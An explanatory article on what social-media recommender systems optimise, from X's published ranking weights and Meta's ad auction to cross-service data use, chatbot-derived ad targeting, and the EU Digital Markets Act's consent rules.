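# What recommender systems optimise besides engagement and advertising revenue

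## What does a recommender system optimise, and how is the objective set?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X, choose the next video on TikTok and YouTube, and arrange the listings in online shops. Each has an objective, which is the quantity its engineers design it to maximise.

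In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own software did. Social platforms mostly ranked by predicted engagement instead, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Engagement is easy to measure because every visit produces clicks and pauses, whereas few people rate things. It also suits the business, since most large feeds earn their money from advertising and someone who stays longer sees more ads.

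"Engagement" is too vague to program. A like and an angry reply both qualify, so an engineer has to decide how much weight to give each before a computer can rank posts by engagement.

### From millions of posts to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because the company has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that accompanies the code, describes the steps that run when someone opens the feed.

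The system first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow. Candidate retrieval then narrows a huge number of posts to a manageable pool. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another called Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. Phoenix turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

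Phoenix then uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which the engineers adapted from a language model made by xAI, the AI company of X's owner, Elon Musk. The transformer estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, follow or mute its author, report it and so on. The guide lists fifteen such actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code as it stood in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions, some of them for continuous quantities such as seconds of viewing.

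The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, makes some adjustments and sorts the posts by score. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. According to JOPR, the system ranks a few thousand candidates, keeps the top 50 and shows the user 35; the extra 15 replace any that the filter removes.

The transformer scores each post with access to the user's history but not to the other candidates. Each score therefore applies to one post for one user, not to the feed as a whole.

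Meta describes the first steps of Facebook's process in much the same order. The system collects new posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaves out those that staff or software have flagged for breaking the rules, and uses thousands of signals to predict what the user will find most interesting.

### The value model

Engineers often call the weighted sum of predicted actions a value model. In its general form:

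score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions

Take two posts and a model with only two actions. For a given user, post A has a 0.05 probability of a like and a 0.08 probability of a reply. Post B has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.02 probability of a reply. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5:

- Post A: (1 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.08) = 0.45
- Post B: (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.02) = 0.20

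Post A scores much higher than post B. If both actions have a weight of 1, post A scores 0.13 and post B scores 0.12. Post B scores higher once a like has more than 1.2 times the weight of a reply.

The posts and the user were the same in each of these cases. A neural network learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people set the policy by choosing the weights. X's engineers write that they have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from their system, but that describes how the model estimates relevance. The weights are still fixed numbers in a configuration file that X's staff edit.

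### The weights X has published

Twitter published an engagement formula in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes as a first for a major social media platform. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the rest of the release highly redacted and incomplete.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new system's code within a week, and to do so again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the code on 20 January. An update on 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders can run and a module that places ads in the feed. The accompanying guide described the weighted sum but did not give the values of the weights.

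The numbers came out on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026). *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) gives the fullest list, which agrees with the figures Antipov and JOPR took from the code. The table compares those values with two other sets of weights. The 2023 weights come from *Engagement Weight Calculator* (ernests), except for the report weight, which comes from *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* (helloai). The December 2026 weights come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model's help. All of these are second-hand readings of a file that X revises often. A dash means the source gives no figure.

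| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply, where user and author follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply, otherwise | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Quote the post | – | 5 | – |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
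| Click on the author's profile | 12 | 0 | – |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | – | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | about −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 weights were used with different prediction models, so ratios within a column are more informative than differences between columns. The largest weight that year, 75, was for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

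X's engineers explain in a code comment, cited by Foreground Digital, that each weight in the table reflects both how much the company values an action and how often the action happens. Few people copy links. If users copied links one-fortieth as often as they liked posts, the two actions would on average add the same amount to a score, despite weights of 20 and 0.5. An outsider who doesn't know the average rates can't tell how much of the 20 reflects preference and how much compensates for rarity. Social Media Today treated the weights as a measure of value alone when it concluded that X wants to encourage people to copy links and share them elsewhere.

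The same confusion produced a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X's developers explained in the code on 14 August that the weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times lower than the probability of a like. On those figures, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add to an average post. They can still greatly lower the score of a post that looks likely to offend. With the August weights for ordinary likes and replies, post A scores 0.425, and a predicted report probability of 0.2 per cent would bring it below zero.

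It is less clear whether groups can exploit this by reporting a post together. Antipov, following X's comments in the code, says that a report mostly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and counts only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. JOPR is more cautious and says that coordinated reports could still influence the model's training or X's separate moderation systems.

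### What happens after the sum

Five further adjustments follow the weighted sum in the August code, by JOPR's reading:

- Where the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
- One little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around position 15 or 16.
- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third about 44 per cent, and so on down to a floor of 25 per cent.
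- Posts from strangers keep 75 per cent of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.
- A final step penalises posts that closely resemble others in the selection. A single setting, 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, determines how far score counts against variety.

Several of these adjustments have little to do with immediate engagement. They help newcomers or keep one voice from filling a feed, and X accepts a lower predicted score in exchange. X may well expect variety to bring people back more often, in which case the adjustments serve engagement over a longer period, but we can't tell from the code alone.

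Staff also keep changing the weights. Mick recorded the "not interested" weight as −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two increases are exactly 10 per cent each, which looks more like a manual adjustment than a new statistical estimate. Because the weight of a like rose faster over the same months, the penalty measured in likes fell from about 86 to about 79, although Mick presents the series as a rising penalty.

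A prediction can also be in the formula without affecting the ranking, if its weight is zero. Mick found a score for whether a user finishes a video, with a weight of zero. In August, a yes-or-no prediction of whether the user would linger on a post also had a weight of zero, while each predicted second of viewing added 0.004. Musk said in October 2026 that X was working on better predictions of viewing time and of which posts people read to the end. X has not explained how much these will count relative to likes and replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Without a weight, they would not change the order of the feed.

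### What X has not published

*What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists the main things X has kept back: the trained values of the live Phoenix model, the ads auction, how it assembles a user's history, and the instructions for Grox, its system for classifying posts. The code gives several cut-off values only as the placeholder 9.99. Outsiders can therefore work out how X turns a given set of probabilities into a score, but they cannot reproduce the probabilities.

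Outsiders cannot confirm from the code alone that X runs what it has published. In July 2026 Musk promised to release all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to compare it with the live system, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. An X executive quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) welcomed the idea of outsiders submitting improvements to the algorithm, but X would still decide which ones to adopt.

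Even the complete code would not show how much a higher score increases a tweet's audience. The increase is not proportionate, because each extra viewer's reaction feeds back into later predictions. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two or four, and the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that their reach could grow by less than double or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only the company could know the actual effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

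### How ads enter the feed

Advertisements reach a feed through an auction that takes place each time there is a space to fill. Meta tells advertisers that the winner is the ad with the highest total value:

total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a purchase. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this user will produce that result. Ad quality includes feedback from people who have hidden the ad, so a well-liked ad can beat one with a higher bid.

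Suppose one shop bids £10 for a purchase and the system estimates the probability of that purchase at 0.5 per cent. A second shop bids £4, with a probability of 2 per cent. Multiplying each bid by its probability gives £0.05 and £0.08, so the second shop wins unless the first makes up the £0.03 difference on quality.

The calculation closely resembles the value model, since both multiply the probability that a person will take an action on an item by the value assigned to that action. The platform sets that value through its weights in the feed, while the advertiser sets it through the bid in the auction. Both probabilities can be estimated from the same history of clicks and pauses. Meta's engineers wrote in 2025 that they train GEM, a large model for ad recommendations, on people's responses to ordinary posts as well as to ads.

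Ad placement can also change the order of posts, for reasons unrelated to the reader. On X, a program inserts ads into the ranked posts. JOPR found that by default this program separates posts that advertisers would accept next to their ads from posts that they would not, and that it may reorder the feed so that ads appear only beside acceptable posts.

### Goals, proxies and business targets

A company's stated goal for its feed can differ from the proxy its software measures, and both can differ from the business target by which managers judge success. Facebook's best-known ranking change involved all three. The stated goal, which Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018, was to favour "meaningful social interactions", above all between friends and family. The proxy was a points scale, which the Wall Street Journal described in 2021 from internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji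 reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were. As for the business target, the newspaper reported that managers had been worried because people were posting and commenting less.

Arguments draw comments as reliably as friendship does. Facebook's researchers later warned colleagues that the change was rewarding outrage in politics and news. The software was increasing the metric it had been given, but increasing that metric no longer served the goal.

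Engineers use experiments to tie the weights to the business target. They typically give a random group of users a feed with new weights and compare that group with everyone else on measures such as daily visits, time spent or advertising income. If the measures improve, they keep the new weights. They may therefore keep a weight because it brings people back, even if its designers first chose it for another reason. Antipov notes that some settings in X's code depend on which experimental group a user belongs to.

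Writers and publishers adapt to a proxy too. Once replies increase a post's reach, some people write posts only to draw replies. X has responded by labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Mick takes X's description of the reply label to mean that predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score, but could not confirm that the last switch in the process was on. By using such a label, X concedes that a reply does not always indicate what X wanted it to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, trace the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values to engagement itself, and specifically to conflicts of value within what people engage with.

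A ranking formula does not have to include engagement. Engineers can add a term for anything they can predict or label. They can rank by what users say they value, using survey answers to train the predictions. They can favour accurate or well-sourced material, or use bridging, which ranks posts higher when people on different sides of a divide approve of them. Some designers aim to improve users' health or long-term satisfaction, others to spread attention more fairly among authors. An owner or a government may want the feed to advance its own aims, but a feed can also have political effects that nobody intended. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 people which suggests that X's feed may move opinions in a conservative direction. A chronological feed uses no predictions and shows posts from followed accounts with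 the newest first. Designers can also let users choose how posts are ranked. In September 2026 the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people inspect and change how their own feed ranks posts, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) describe in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*.

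## How does data from one service shape recommendations and ads on another?

The predictions behind a feed or an ad auction depend on data about each person, much of which companies collect outside the app where they use it. Cross-service data is personal data that a company collects in one app, site or product and uses in another. Profiling is the automated processing of such data to infer or predict things about someone.

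Suppose Anna, who lives in the United States, uses Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which Meta owns. On Monday she asks Meta AI, the chatbot in those apps, for easy hiking routes. On Tuesday she buys a tent from an outdoor shop's website. By Wednesday her Instagram feed could contain videos of mountain trails and an ad for boots from a shop she has never visited.

### Collecting the data

Meta can record what Anna does in its own apps without help from other companies, such as how long she spends on Instagram or how often she comments on Facebook. That record includes her conversations with the chatbot. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers her prompts, the chatbot's responses, the actions she requests and her feedback. The policy also covers what other people tell the chatbot about her.

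Anna bought the tent on another company's website, so Meta learns of the purchase only if the shop has installed one of Meta's tools. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) describes the two most common. A pixel is a few lines of code, or an invisible image one pixel wide, on the shop's web pages. When Anna pays, the pixel reports the purchase to Meta. A software development kit (SDK) does the same job inside a mobile app. Shops install these tools because the data helps them aim their ads and count the resulting sales. TikTok, Snapchat, Pinterest and X offer advertisers their own versions.

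Pixels usually rely on third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise the same browser on different sites. Apple began restricting them in its Safari browser in 2017. Google announced in early 2020 that it would remove them from Chrome, but by July 2024 it had decided to leave the choice to users (*CriteoPrivateAds*, 2025). Since 2021 Apple has also required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites.

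A shop can send purchase records from its own server to Meta's through the Conversions API, without using the customer's browser. Meta requires businesses to have a lawful basis for sharing this data, according to *Off-Platform Tracking via Meta Business Tools*, ConductAtlas' summary of Meta's privacy policy. The policy text it quotes also mentions offline interactions, so Meta can also receive records of in-store purchases.

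### Matching it to one person

Meta can't use a record of a tent purchase to personalise Anna's feed until it connects the record to her account. The chat is easy to connect because she was logged in when she wrote it. Meta can then use the chat in another app through Accounts Center, its tool for linking a person's accounts.

In the tent example, Meta may recognise a cookie in Anna's browser. If there is no cookie, the shop can send a hash of her email address. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same address always produces the same string, and reversing the calculation is impractical. The shop hashes the address Anna typed at the checkout, Meta hashes its users' addresses, and Meta's software looks for a match.

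Hashing hides Anna's email address from anyone who doesn't already have it, but Meta has it, so a match identifies her as surely as the plain address would. The method fails if she gives the shop her work address and Facebook her private one. A shared family tablet can also link one person's browsing to another's account.

### From an event to a prediction

Engineers can feed the matched event to a ranking model as a feature, a single input such as "bought camping equipment in the past week". They can also have the model condense her whole history into a user vector, a list of numbers learned from behaviour. X's Phoenix component compares such a vector with one for each post. A common way to measure the fit is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results.

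Suppose Anna's vector has three numbers, corresponding to the outdoors, cooking and football. Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers rarely have a clear meaning. On Sunday her vector is (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). A trail video has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), and a recipe video has (0, 0.9, 0.1).

- Trail video: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.24
- Recipe video: (0.2 × 0) + (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.55

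If the chat and the tent raise Anna's first number from 0.2 to 0.7, the trail video's score rises to 0.69 and the recipe video's stays at 0.55. The trail video now ranks first, although nobody has changed the weights on likes or comments.

Anna's new interest changes the ad auction in the same way. Say a boot shop bids $10 per purchase and the system estimates a 0.2 per cent chance that she will buy. Leaving aside ad quality, the ad is worth 2 cents in the auction and loses to a rival worth 5 cents. If the chat and the tent raise the estimate to 0.8 per cent, the boot ad is worth 8 cents and wins.

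Meta also uses purchases on outside websites to train its ad model to predict who will buy. Once the outdoor shop has reported who bought tents, Meta's software can look for similar people and show them the shop's ads. Anna's purchase can therefore change the ads that strangers see, and she may see different ads because of what they bought, even if she has blocked every pixel.

### Meta's use of chatbot conversations

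Meta began using conversations with its AI features to choose posts and ads on 16 December 2025. Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots, just as if they had liked a hiking page. Voice conversations count as well as typed ones. Meta did not explain in the announcement how its software extracts an interest from a conversation, or how much a chat counts relative to a like.

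Meta combines AI conversations only across accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center. If Anna had used WhatsApp to ask Meta's AI about hiking, but had not added WhatsApp to her Accounts Center, the conversation would not have affected her Facebook or Instagram feed.

Meta also said it does not choose ads based on what people tell the chatbot about their health, politics, sexuality, race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It made no such commitment about the posts it recommends. The change applied in "most regions", but not in the EU, the UK or South Korea at launch.

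Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reported that Anna can keep her conversations from influencing ads only by not using Meta AI. Meta pointed to its ad preferences and feed controls, which let Anna ask for less of a topic after it has appeared. Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, told reporters that many people had assumed the company already used their chats this way.

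Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that the chatbot might start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target. She also expected Meta to have more reason to keep people chatting. Meta replied that ads would not appear inside the conversations. That doesn't answer either concern, because Meta can now earn money from a conversation later, through ads in the feed. But Bender was describing an incentive, and she offered no evidence that Meta had designed its chatbot to act on it.

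Naidu also found that Facebook's new policy no longer details the information Meta uses to choose ads, and that Meta had removed the list of factors that shape the Facebook feed. In a companion note, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025), Naidu reports that Meta may use the conversations for ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. Anna's question about hiking routes could therefore affect the ads she sees in another company's game.

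### What changed in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Meta used purchases and visits reported by other businesses to personalise ads, but not posts. In June, Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it would also use this data to personalise the feed and its chatbot's answers. Someone who had bought a tent online, for example, might see more short videos about camping. The change began in July in the United States and several other countries, and Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses* described it as global, with only a handful of countries excluded.

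What Anna tells the chatbot can now alter her feed, and her purchases elsewhere can alter the chatbot's replies.

At the same time, Meta withdrew "Your activity off Meta technologies", a privacy setting that had let people disconnect their accounts from the data that businesses shared with Meta. A second setting, now named "Activity from other businesses", lets them stop Meta from using that data to personalise ads, posts and chatbot answers. Meta said that the two settings overlapped, but the old one kept the data from being linked to an account, while the remaining one only limits how Meta uses it. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* points out that Meta has not said that switching off personalisation deletes the data or separates it from the account. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*, adds that switching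 it off does not stop Meta from collecting more data.

No single setting covers all the data Instagram uses for AI and ads, so Božović (2026), in *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads*, advises readers to check the settings for each source separately, including linked accounts and location. According to the digital-rights group EFF, people whose Facebook and Instagram accounts are not in the same Accounts Center have to change the settings twice.

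Meta changed its terms again in October 2026 so that it could use more of people's data to train AI. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, explains that people in the EU and UK can object to some of these uses. Training a chatbot on Anna's posts is separate from using them to rank her feed, so objecting to one does not necessarily stop the other.

### WhatsApp and Google

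Meta can use data from Facebook and Instagram to target ads in WhatsApp Status, the app's section for photos and updates that disappear after a day. It announced these ads in June 2025. WhatsApp itself provides little data for targeting, because encryption keeps Meta from reading private messages. Meta said it would use a person's city or country, their language, the channels they follow and their reactions to ads. For people who have added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, it would also use their ad preferences and information from their other Meta accounts.

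If Anna keeps WhatsApp separate, an advertiser can reach her there as an English speaker in Denver, but if she links it, the boot shop can reach her as someone who has been watching trail videos on Instagram. According to PPC Land, Meta told the European Commission in March 2026 that WhatsApp ads would reach the EU within weeks. Meta asks users there whether they want to link WhatsApp, and says it will not combine their data if they decline.

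Google has more services to draw data from. Since March 2024 it has let people in the EU choose which of seven services to link: Search, YouTube, Maps, Play, Chrome, Shopping and its advertising services. If someone links Search and YouTube, their search for hiking boots can influence the videos that YouTube recommends.

Google's AI assistant, Gemini, uses personal data to answer questions. In August 2025 Google added a setting called Personal Context, on by default, that lets Gemini use what it has learned from past conversations. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, first for paying subscribers in the United States. This feature is off by default, but users can turn it on to let Gemini use their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and searches. If Anna asked it to plan a weekend, Gemini could find her cabin booking in her email and suggest trails nearby. It wouldn't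 need a user vector, because it could look up the booking when she asks.

### What the data is worth to advertisers

Wernerfelt and colleagues measured how much advertisers on Facebook and Instagram gain from purchase data collected outside those platforms. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the research. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but could not block its publication over its findings.

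For one week in autumn 2021, the researchers ran an experiment inside each of 70,909 live ad campaigns. They set aside two groups, each with 5 per cent of the campaign's audience and budget. In one group, Meta's software aimed the ads at people likely to buy, and in the other, at people likely to click. Meta records clicks itself but relies on the advertiser's pixel or SDK for data on purchases. In both groups, the researchers withheld the ads from a random tenth of people so they could measure how many customers bought because of the ads.

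When the software optimised for purchases, the median campaign spent $38.16 on each extra customer, or gained about 26.2 customers per $1,000. When it optimised for clicks, the median campaign gained 6.2 fewer per $1,000. That leaves about 20 customers per $1,000, or $49.93 per customer, an increase of 31 per cent. This estimate combines two medians, which may not come from the same campaign. At these rates, an advertiser with the median weekly budget of $1,259 would gain about 25 customers instead of 33.

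Ads aimed at buyers still had the advantage six months later. In a one-week snapshot, they cost $112.69 per extra customer, which would rise to $154.77 if they were aimed at clickers instead. But about a tenth of campaigns would have won more customers by aiming for clicks, perhaps because software that looks for likely buyers also finds people who would have bought without seeing an ad.

The researchers concluded that small advertisers have the most to lose, which is true of the number of customers lost. The median small advertiser lost 17.6 customers per $1,000 spent, and the median large one lost 3.8. But small advertisers' ads worked much better to begin with, so their cost per customer rose proportionally less. The paper calculates a rise of 28 per cent for small advertisers and 39 per cent for large ones.

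This experiment removed only one use of off-platform data, although people often cite it as a test of removing the data itself. The software stopped optimising for purchases, but its predictions could still use what pixels had previously reported about people. Removing all the data would probably cost advertisers more. However, the researchers had to use a simpler click model than Meta's usual one, which inflated the measured cost. In a separate test, the simpler model raised the cost per purchase by 10 per cent, but correcting for this left the main result similar.

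The experiment shows what happens when one advertiser loses the data while competitors keep it. If all advertisers lost it at once, ad prices would change and Meta would develop other methods. Wernerfelt and colleagues published the work in *Marketing Science* in 2025, but the experiment's data are from 2021, before Meta built its current ad models.

### What recommendations lose without personal data

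An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, went much further. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took a random group from 555,800 customers and stopped the homepage algorithm from using any personal data about them, including their demographics and their past browsing, clicks and purchases. With only product and seller data left, the algorithm recommended whatever was popular.

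The share of recommended products that people clicked on fell from 4.5 to 1.1 per cent. The value of sales from the homepage fell by 81.1 per cent, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. The algorithm had been choosing from about 4 million products. It now showed about 280,000, and the top thousand filled 90 per cent of the places.

Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90 per cent of their homepage sales value, and leading sellers lost 79 per cent. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary by Sun's former school, USC Marshall, reports that large, well-known merchants did not suffer significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the leading sellers' 79 per cent loss. It also reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns.

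Many customers found what they wanted another way. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how the same customers used the search bar, which the experiment did not change. The table gives average changes per customer.

| Measure | Lost on the homepage | Gained in search | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | 39.03 | 8.53 | 22% |
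| Clicks | 4.42 | 0.31 | 7% |
| Sales value | 1.11 | 0.58 | 53% |

People clicked far less, but purchases elsewhere replaced more than half of the lost spending, which suggests that much of the lost clicking was browsing without intent to buy. The total effect on sales was much smaller than the headline figure. Yuan and colleagues report that purchases through search rose by 6.4 per cent. If that refers to sales value, search was bringing in about 9.1 units per customer against 1.4 from the homepage, and combined sales fell by only about 5 per cent.

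The experiment ran for one ordinary day in the summer of 2019, which was too short for customers to change their habits or for Alibaba to build a better algorithm for working without personal data. A shop that expected to lose the data permanently could base its recommendations on the time of day or the product a person is looking at, which would probably work better than a list of bestsellers.

The result also doesn't show how much data from other services is worth, because Alibaba's algorithm lost each customer's history on Alibaba itself, which is probably the best guide to what they will buy there. For Anna, the equivalent would be Instagram losing its record of every video she had ever watched, which would matter much more than losing the tent purchase alone.

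### What platforms and users gain

Platforms profit from cross-service data because advertisers pay more for ads that bring in customers. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) collects several estimates of the revenue at stake when tracking is limited. Ads shown to people who had opted out of behavioural advertising earned 52 per cent less than ads shown to those who allowed it. Giving users gradual control through Apple's permission prompt reduced advertising revenue by 20 per cent, and limits on tracking cookies could put €904 million a year at risk.

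The 52 per cent figure comes from comparing two groups at a time when advertisers could choose between them. If nobody could be targeted, advertisers would probably still spend some of their budgets on untargeted ads instead of moving all the money elsewhere. Platforms that collect a lot of data from their own apps might gain at the expense of those that depend on outside data. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that restrictions could favour whichever platforms keep the most tracking data, but did not measure platforms' profits.

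The benefit to users is the least certain of the three. Better matching can save them time, and the Alibaba customers who turned to the search bar had to look for products themselves instead of finding them on the homepage. Wernerfelt and colleagues treat their six-month result as a hint that targeted ads lead people to products they like, since people rarely keep buying a product they dislike. They add that repeated advertising or habit could also explain the purchases.

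The most direct evidence about users comes from a nine-year experiment in which Facebook showed a random group no ads in their feeds. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 users how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a while, using a method that rewards honest answers. The amounts did not differ significantly between users who saw ads and those who didn't. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Meta.

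In an earlier version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024), the median user wanted $31.95 a month to give up Facebook, and the sample was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18 between users who saw ads and users who didn't. Ads therefore make little difference to how much the typical user values Facebook, either because people hardly mind them or because useful ads make up for annoying ones. But the researchers compared ads with no ads, not personalised ads with generic ones, so Anna might value Facebook just as much if Meta had never received data about her tent.

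## When may a company combine data from its services?

If Anna lived in Dublin instead of the United States, Meta would need her consent before using the tent purchase to choose her ads or posts. The requirement comes from Article 5(2) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, a competition law for the largest platforms.

The DMA binds only gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025, which did not include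 X, were Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft.

For each gatekeeper the Commission lists the "core platform services" that the rules cover. Meta's are Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its advertising business.

### Four bans and the consent that lifts them

Article 5(2) has four points, each of which bans something unless the user agrees to it.

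- Point (a) covers outside data used for ads. The outdoor shop uses Meta's advertising tools, so Meta may not process Anna's purchase there in order to provide ads. Of the four points, only this one is limited to advertising.
- Point (b) bans combining personal data from a core platform service with personal data from any other service, whether the gatekeeper or another company runs it. Merging Anna's Facebook and Instagram histories would count. So would adding the tent to her Instagram history to rank her feed, as Meta began doing for American users in July 2026.
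- Point (c) bans cross-use, which means using data from a core platform service in another service that the company provides separately, or the reverse. It applies even if nobody merges the data. If YouTube looked up Anna's last Google search, recommended one video and then discarded the search, Google would have cross-used it.
- Point (d) bans signing people in to other services in order to combine their data. A gatekeeper may not log Anna in to its video app when she opens her email if it does so to join the two records.

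To lift a ban, the gatekeeper must offer the user a specific choice and obtain consent as defined by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If Anna refuses or later withdraws her consent, the gatekeeper may ask her again for the same purpose only once a year.

The answer depends largely on what counts as a separate service, because data that stays within a single service is not being combined. Meta went to court to challenge the designation of Messenger and Marketplace, Facebook's section for second-hand goods, as separate core platform services. The European Commission removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025 because it had fewer than 10,000 business users. In June 2026 the EU's General Court ruled partly in Meta's favour, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

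### Why a competition law uses a privacy test

The Commission is concerned that gatekeepers hold vast amounts of data that competitors can't get. A new photo app that copies Instagram's features would still lack ten years of Facebook activity. Legislators mostly let users decide whether gatekeepers may combine their data, rather than banning the practice or making gatekeepers share the data, so they had to define what counts as a real decision.

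Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The legislators borrowed this definition, so companies do not have to meet a second standard of consent, and the Commission can draw on existing court rulings.

The DMA is still stricter than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a company can justify using personal data on any of six grounds. Article 5(2) of the DMA leaves gatekeepers with four: consent, a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, and tasks in the public interest. It excludes performing a contract and the company's "legitimate interests", both of which Meta had relied on for its ads.

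However, a privacy test may do little for competition. If almost everyone clicks "agree", the gatekeeper can obey the law and still keep its advantage. The Commission reports that a "significant percentage" of users refused when Microsoft and Alphabet asked for consent, but it gives no figure.

### How Meta came to charge people for refusing

The dispute with Meta began before the DMA existed. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. It treated a breach of the GDPR as an abuse of a dominant market position. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a commentary in *European Papers*, reports that this approach excited both competition and privacy lawyers. Facebook appealed, and a German court referred the case to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as case C-252/21.

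The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 4 July 2023 that a competition authority can find a breach of the GDPR while examining an abuse of dominance, according to the court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023). The authority must take account of privacy regulators' decisions. The court also held that Meta could not justify personalised advertising as a legitimate interest without users' consent, and it doubted that Meta needed to personalise content to provide a social network. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, the court said, but users must be free to refuse and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

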